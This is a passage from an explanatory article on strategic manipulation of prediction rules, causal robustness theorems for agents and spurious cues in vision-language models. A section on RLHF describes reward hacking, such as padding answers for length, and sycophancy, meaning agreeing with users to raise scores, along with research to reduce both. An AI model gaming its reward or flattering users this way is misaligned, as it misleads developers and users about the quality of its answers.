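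In the first stage, the researchers recorded ordinary behaviour, then offered randomly chosen payments for single actions, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones. People who reported good technical skills found manipulation about 9% easier on average. In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a particular trait, such as high income or intelligence. Some faced an ordinary decision rule, and others faced a strategy-robust one. Some also saw the formula and a calculator for their earnings.

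For income, the ordinary rule added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate. The table shows each rule's typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error), comparing what it paid people with what they should have received given their actual traits.

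| Target | Rule | Error if secret | Error if disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| All traits | Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |
| Income | Ordinary | $3.55 | $3.68 |
| Income | Strategy-robust | $3.53 | $3.48 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23% across all traits. When disclosed, the strategy-robust rule had an error only 9.3% higher than that of the secret ordinary rule. The difference between the two disclosed rules was statistically significant across all traits (p = 0.021), but not for income alone (p = 0.495).

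People responded less precisely than the two-step game assumes. When they knew the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% when they knew only the target. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) cites an earlier version of the experiment as evidence against the standard model, and shows that the model's stable solutions exist only if everyone is perfectly strategic. The strategy-robust rule in Kenya allows for some of this imprecision by treating people's ability to manipulate as uncertain, which accounted for much of the rule's advantage.

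The experiment tested only protection against gaming. Making more calls for a week doesn't raise anyone's income or intelligence, so participants had almost no way to improve the outcomes being predicted. Even without manipulation, the features were weak predictors, explaining about 3% of the variation in income.

The method could work even if none of the features caused the target. The researchers did need to know how payments affect behaviour, which they learned by randomising the payments. Guesses about this effect may sometimes be good enough. The team also asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond. According to the online appendix of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the estimated error of a disclosed income rule was $3.88 with ordinary training, $3.64 with costs from the survey and $3.59 with costs from the experiment. For the intelligence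 rule, using the survey made no difference.

### When the applicant is a training algorithm

Developers of language models often train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict which of two responses people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted scores. The training algorithm can adapt to the reward model much as a loan applicant adapts to a lender's model. If people tended to choose longer answers in the preference data, the algorithm can raise the score by making answers longer without making them better. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Training can also raise the score by making the model agree with the user, which is called *sycophancy*.

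Unlike a loan applicant, the algorithm receives scores for a huge number of responses, so the developer cannot keep the rule secret from it. What it changes still depends on how much effort each change takes. Suppose that raising quality by one point takes 5 units of training effort, while lengthening a response by one step takes 1 unit, and that the reward model adds b points per step. Ten units of effort add 2 points through quality or 10b points through length, so length raises the score more if b is above 0.2. The developer therefore doesn't need to remove the effect of length entirely, but a cue that takes very little effort to change can do harm even with a very small weight.

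*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes these failures to associations in the preference data that do not reflect causes. It adds a training penalty meant to keep the reward model from relying on those associations, and reports less sycophancy, less discrimination and less bias from length and irrelevant concepts on synthetic and real datasets.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the reward model's internal representation into a causal and a non-causal part. The paper groups preferred responses to mathematical problems by length and compares the groups' average scores. The split model's averages barely varied (standard deviation 0.03), while strong competing methods were considerably more sensitive to length. The paper calls sensitivity to length only a "plausible contributor" to reward hacking.

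A score that does not vary with length is desirable only if length has nothing to do with quality. Some proofs need more steps than others, and a reward model that did not account for this could favour answers that leave steps out. Also, the length measurement shows only that one known cue has lost its influence on the scores of responses from ordinary test sets, but a training algorithm can search for cues that nobody has measured.

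A reward model can also learn sycophancy from its target. It predicts what people prefer, and if people like being agreed with, agreement is a cause of their preference. Even a perfect causal model of the preference data would therefore reward agreement. To remove sycophancy, the developer must either use a target closer to quality, such as ratings from people who have checked the facts, or decide that some causes of preference should not count.

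### Are causal features safe from gaming?

Using only causal features prevents gaming if people can change the recorded feature only by changing the cause itself, but often they can misreport it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenya study, describes a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer. After local officials in Colombia learned the rule for a welfare programme, the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. If the 20 rejected applicants in the lending example hid their debts instead of paying them off, the lender would again see only 75% of its loans repaid.

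Real causes can also be hard to change. In the income example, a person who earns 30 and has the hidden bonus would already repay a loan, but has to earn 20 more to get one. Someone who cannot do that does not benefit from the rule's good incentives. Björkegren and colleagues object that restricting a model to supposedly stable features treats each behaviour as either impossible or effortless to manipulate, although most fall in between. In their simulations, dropping the most manipulable features from the Kenyan rules also removed useful information and sometimes made predictions worse.

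Suppose 80% of the borrowers selected by a rule based only on causes repay, and nobody can game that rule. Under the contact-list rule, 54 of the 60 approved borrowers, or 90%, repay at first. If n of the 20 rejected applicants game the contact-list rule, and 30% of those repay, the share of loans repaid becomes (54 + 0.3n)/(60 + n). This stays above 80% until n reaches 12, so a lender that expects fewer than 12 applicants to game the contact-list rule would expect a higher repayment rate from using it.

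*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that even a causal classifier that nobody games faces a covariate shift, because people who improve move to feature values that may have been rare in training. Horowitz and Rosenfeld also observe that most earlier work combining causality with strategic behaviour aimed to encourage improvement, not to keep predictions accurate.

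Manipulation can make a non-causal feature more informative when the people the lender wants to approve find it easier or more worthwhile to change the feature than others do. If only the six rejected applicants who would repay had added contacts, borrowers would have repaid 60 of the lender's 66 loans, or about 91%.

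## Whether robustness requires a causal model

The methods for invariance and transport start from causal assumptions and derive predictors that withstand certain shifts. The converse question is whether any system that does well under enough shifts must have learned causal structure, even if its developers never thought about causes.

Richens and Everitt prove a theorem to this effect. An *agent* in the theorem is any system that makes a decision from what it observes, such as a diagnosis from a scan. The agent's *policy* is its rule for deciding, and a *utility* function scores each decision given the state of the world. *Regret*, δ, is how far the agent's average utility falls short of the best possible in a given domain.

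If the agent's regret is at most δ after every shift in a large set, then its policies determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the utility, including the arrows and the mechanisms. When δ = 0, the model is exact. For small δ, the error in each probability grows in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may omit arrows with weak effects but contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that a causal model with small errors is enough to compute policies with small regret.

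### Finding where the decision flips

A version of their medical example, with invented numbers, shows how the proof works. A doctor decides whether to prescribe a painkiller but can't see whether the patient has disease X or disease Y. Prescribing it is worth 3 if the patient has Y and −1 if not, because of side effects. Withholding it is worth 0. We know these values and can watch what the doctor decides, but we don't know how common the diseases are or whether X causes Y.

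1. Give everyone disease X, and let p be the share of patients who then have Y. Prescribing is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 on average. If the doctor prescribes, we learn only that p is at least one quarter.
2. Find an intervention that reverses the decision. If nobody has Y, prescribing is worth −1, so the doctor withholds the painkiller.
3. Mix the two. Each patient gets the first intervention with probability q and the second otherwise, and the doctor knows q but not which patient got which. Prescribing is now worth q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1.
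4. Raise q from 0 until the doctor starts to prescribe. This happens when 4pq = 1, so p = 1/(4q).

We then repeat the procedure with nobody having X, and again with X left alone.

| First intervention | q at which the decision flips | Share of patients with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has X | 1/3 | 75% |
| Nobody has X | 1/2 | 50% |
| None | 2/5 | 62.5% |

Changing X changes the share of patients with Y, so X causes Y. The last row is halfway between the other two, so half of the patients normally have X. The doctor's decisions about a painkiller reveal the whole causal model of two diseases that nobody observed. For longer chains of causes, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards.

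If the doctor's regret can reach 0.1, the flip may come a little early or late. The 75% estimate could then fall between 68% and 83%, and the 50% estimate between 45% and 56%. These ranges don't overlap, so the effect of X on Y is still visible. If regret can reach 0.2, both estimates could be 62.5%, and the effect might no longer be visible.

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. When the agent's regret could be up to 30% of the difference in utility between its two decisions, they still recovered the correct causal structure about 90% of the time.

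### What the theorem assumes

Low regret is a stronger requirement than steady accuracy. In the invented hospitals, the opacity rule is always 75% accurate, but the best possible rule reaches 90% in hospital 1, so the opacity rule's regret there is 15 percentage points. The opacity rule contains no information about what produces the mark, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule's regret isn't low.

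**The decision does not affect the environment.** Ordinary classification usually satisfies this condition, because calling a scan "pneumonia" does not change the patient's lungs. The condition fails for a robot, or for a lender whose applicants adapt to its scores. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in MultiAgent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) calls it a strong assumption. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption could be removed, and Ceriscioli and Mohan prove a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025).

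**The shifts are local interventions and mixtures of them.** A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value, adding a constant or swapping "yes" and "no". Richens and Everitt chose these because defining them doesn't require knowing the causal graph. The agent has to cope with such changes to every variable in the environment, including ones it can't see. In the medical example, that includes giving everyone a disease. Real systems rarely face anything so extreme, and the set excludes some shifts they do face, such as changes in selection. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to reveal less of the causal model, but they don't prove how much less.

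**The agent knows which shift has occurred.** This assumption makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that did well without the information could do just as well with it by ignoring it. Any knowledge needed to handle known shifts is therefore also needed to handle unknown ones. But the theorem also assumes that the best policy varies across domains, so no fixed rule can be optimal in all of them. A classifier that receives only an X-ray would have to work out from the image what had changed.

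The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as when X changes how much Y varies but not its average, and only the average matters to the decision. Such a coincidence would have probability zero if the environment's probabilities and utilities came from a smooth random distribution. Near-coincidences matter more in practice, because any positive regret can hide a weak effect.

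### What follows for existing models

Nobody has shown that an existing model meets the theorem's regret condition, so the theorem does not establish that any existing model has a causal model of its environment. Training across many domains rewards a system for learning causal structure, but Richens and Everitt point out that the system can't learn structure that the training data don't determine.

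The recovered causal model is implicit in the agent's policies, and the agent may have acquired it in any way, so the theorem does not imply that developers must supply a causal graph. The result differs in this respect from the theory of selection diagrams, which describes what can carry over to a new domain when all the assumptions are causal. Richens and Everitt wanted to allow for the many other regularities that deep learning can exploit, since assuming that agents use only causal knowledge would have meant assuming their conclusion.

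One may still object that the premise nearly contains the conclusion, since an agent that decides well after every intervention can already answer a great many questions about interventions. Richens and Everitt reply that each answer concerns only the best decision, and that recovering the relations among hidden variables from these answers is surprising. The medical example supports them on this point. But in a later paper on agents with many goals, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write that assuming low regret under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with". The theorem is therefore more useful for working out what full robustness would involve than for finding out whether a particular system has it.

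### Many goals in one environment

That later paper, *General agents contain world models*, replaces shifts with goals. The environment stays the same, and the agent must achieve sequences of up to n sub-goals. A *world model* here means an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its policy determines each P with an error of at most

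√{ 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] }.

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 7.5 percentage points when n = 101 and 2.4 when n = 1,001.

The proof again relies on the point at which the agent's choice flips. In a version from Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), the agent bets on whether an action will lead to a certain state at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its bet shows roughly how likely the action is to lead to that state.

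Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered model's average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

The 2025 theorem doesn't extend to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities. A classifier that labels one X-ray at a time has no multi-step goals, so the theorem is no reason to expect it to contain a world model.

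Handling new goals also requires less causal knowledge than handling new domains. Suppose the state has two parts, X and Y, and X affects Y within a single time step. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows the probabilities of the next state, but those probabilities are usually compatible with Y affecting X instead. The direction starts to matter when someone intervenes on X or Y.

Nayebi argues that the 2024 theorem's regret condition is much stronger than necessary for results of this kind. He requires low regret only on average over a set of test tasks, and allows policies that involve chance. One can approximately recover the effects of actions from such an agent if choosing an action amounts to an intervention. One generally can't recover counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who recovered with a drug would also have recovered without it.

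Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of their environment, as does *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). Nayebi shows that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for different predictions, but only where the tasks test the difference. Different hidden processes can produce the same behaviour on every task of limited length, so good performance doesn't always reveal which process is at work.

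These results also depend on what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term ambiguous and notes that even a policy can be seen as containing an implicit model. Richens and colleagues make this weaker kind of claim. They prove that the probabilities can be extracted from the policy, but not that the agent uses them to plan.

### SpuriVerse

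A competing view is that developers can get enough robustness from broad training data without thinking about causes. This view fits Nastl and Hardt's finding that models using every feature did best in new domains. Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are a natural test of it because they learn from very large and varied datasets.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for unstable cues that mislead these models, starting from questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong.

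1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and made 11,225 errors.
2. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. An umbrella in a sunny scene, for instance, might lead a model to answer "rainy".
3. For each accepted case, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all twenty.
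4. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate with the cue.

This left 124 cues, each with one original question and ten synthetic pictures containing the cue. Random guessing would score 40.7%. The 15 models scored 15–38% on the original questions, 23–51% on the synthetic pictures, and 64–85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The newest models tested were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, so these scores don't describe current systems.

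The researchers' choice of questions exaggerates the problem. GPT-4o was bound to do badly on questions it had already got wrong, and other models may be prone to the same wrong answers. The ordinary questions also differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't reflect the cue alone. The paired pictures provide a cleaner comparison, but a gap of 30 points is only three pictures in ten, and some gaps that large could arise by chance.

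Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16% to 42%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only 2 points. The other two models given the warning reached 50% and 52%.

Yang and colleagues then trained two models on some of the cues and tested them on others. The first two columns of results are for original questions with cues absent from the training data.

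| Further training on | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen cues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Original questions with cues | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic pictures with cues | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

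Training on some cues clearly helped with unseen ones, although each test used only about 25 original questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use more of the whole scene. But in every synthetic training picture, the cue pointed to a wrong answer, so the models may have learned to avoid whatever answer the scene most obviously suggests, a strategy that itself relies on an unstable cue. This would explain why Llama lost almost 17 points on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is often right. The strategy is less useful on the mixed training set, but training on that set still produced large gains on unseen cues, so the models probably also learned something more general.

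Whether mixed training is worthwhile depends on how often misleading cues occur. It raised Llama's accuracy by 29.6 points on questions with cues and lowered it by 8.7 on ordinary ones, so Llama's average accuracy would rise only if more than 23% of questions contained a misleading cue. The threshold for Qwen is about 19%. The human reviewers accepted only 0.3% of the questions in the source benchmarks, though that count excludes any cue that did not fool GPT-4o.

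### Varied data as a set of interventions

The theorem and the case for varied data are compatible up to a point, because differences between data sources can serve as interventions. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of patients from three hospitals where the scanner mark agrees with pneumonia in 90%, 50% and 10% of cases. Each hospital's ward routine is a different intervention on the mechanism that produces the mark. Agreement averages 50% in the pooled data, so ordinary training drops the mark without anyone having to draw a causal graph, just as it drops colour in Colored MNIST when enough training domains reverse colour's association with the label.

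This gives the model a steady accuracy of 75% but not low regret. If the model is also given each patient's hospital, it can use the mark differently in each one and score 90%, 75% and 90%. The hospital's name won't help in a fourth hospital where agreement is 20%. To reach the best possible accuracy there, 80%, the model must be given the new level of agreement and have learned that only the mark's mechanism differs between hospitals. That is causal knowledge of the kind the theorem requires, though it may be implicit.

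Varied data can supply this knowledge only if the sources differ in the right way. A model that has to handle every shift in the features or the target needs to know which causes the other, and labelled data from one domain generally can't show this. Richens and Everitt note that even unlabelled data from new domains can help. If a change in a disease's own mechanism makes the disease more common, a symptom it causes will also become more common, but a symptom that causes the disease will stay as common as before.

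The two views differ on whether broad collections contain enough of these differences. If agreement at the three hospitals were 95%, 90% and 85%, the pooled average would be 90%, and ordinary training would again produce a model that relies on the mark. A collection of web images could come from millions of sources and still show umbrellas mostly in the rain.
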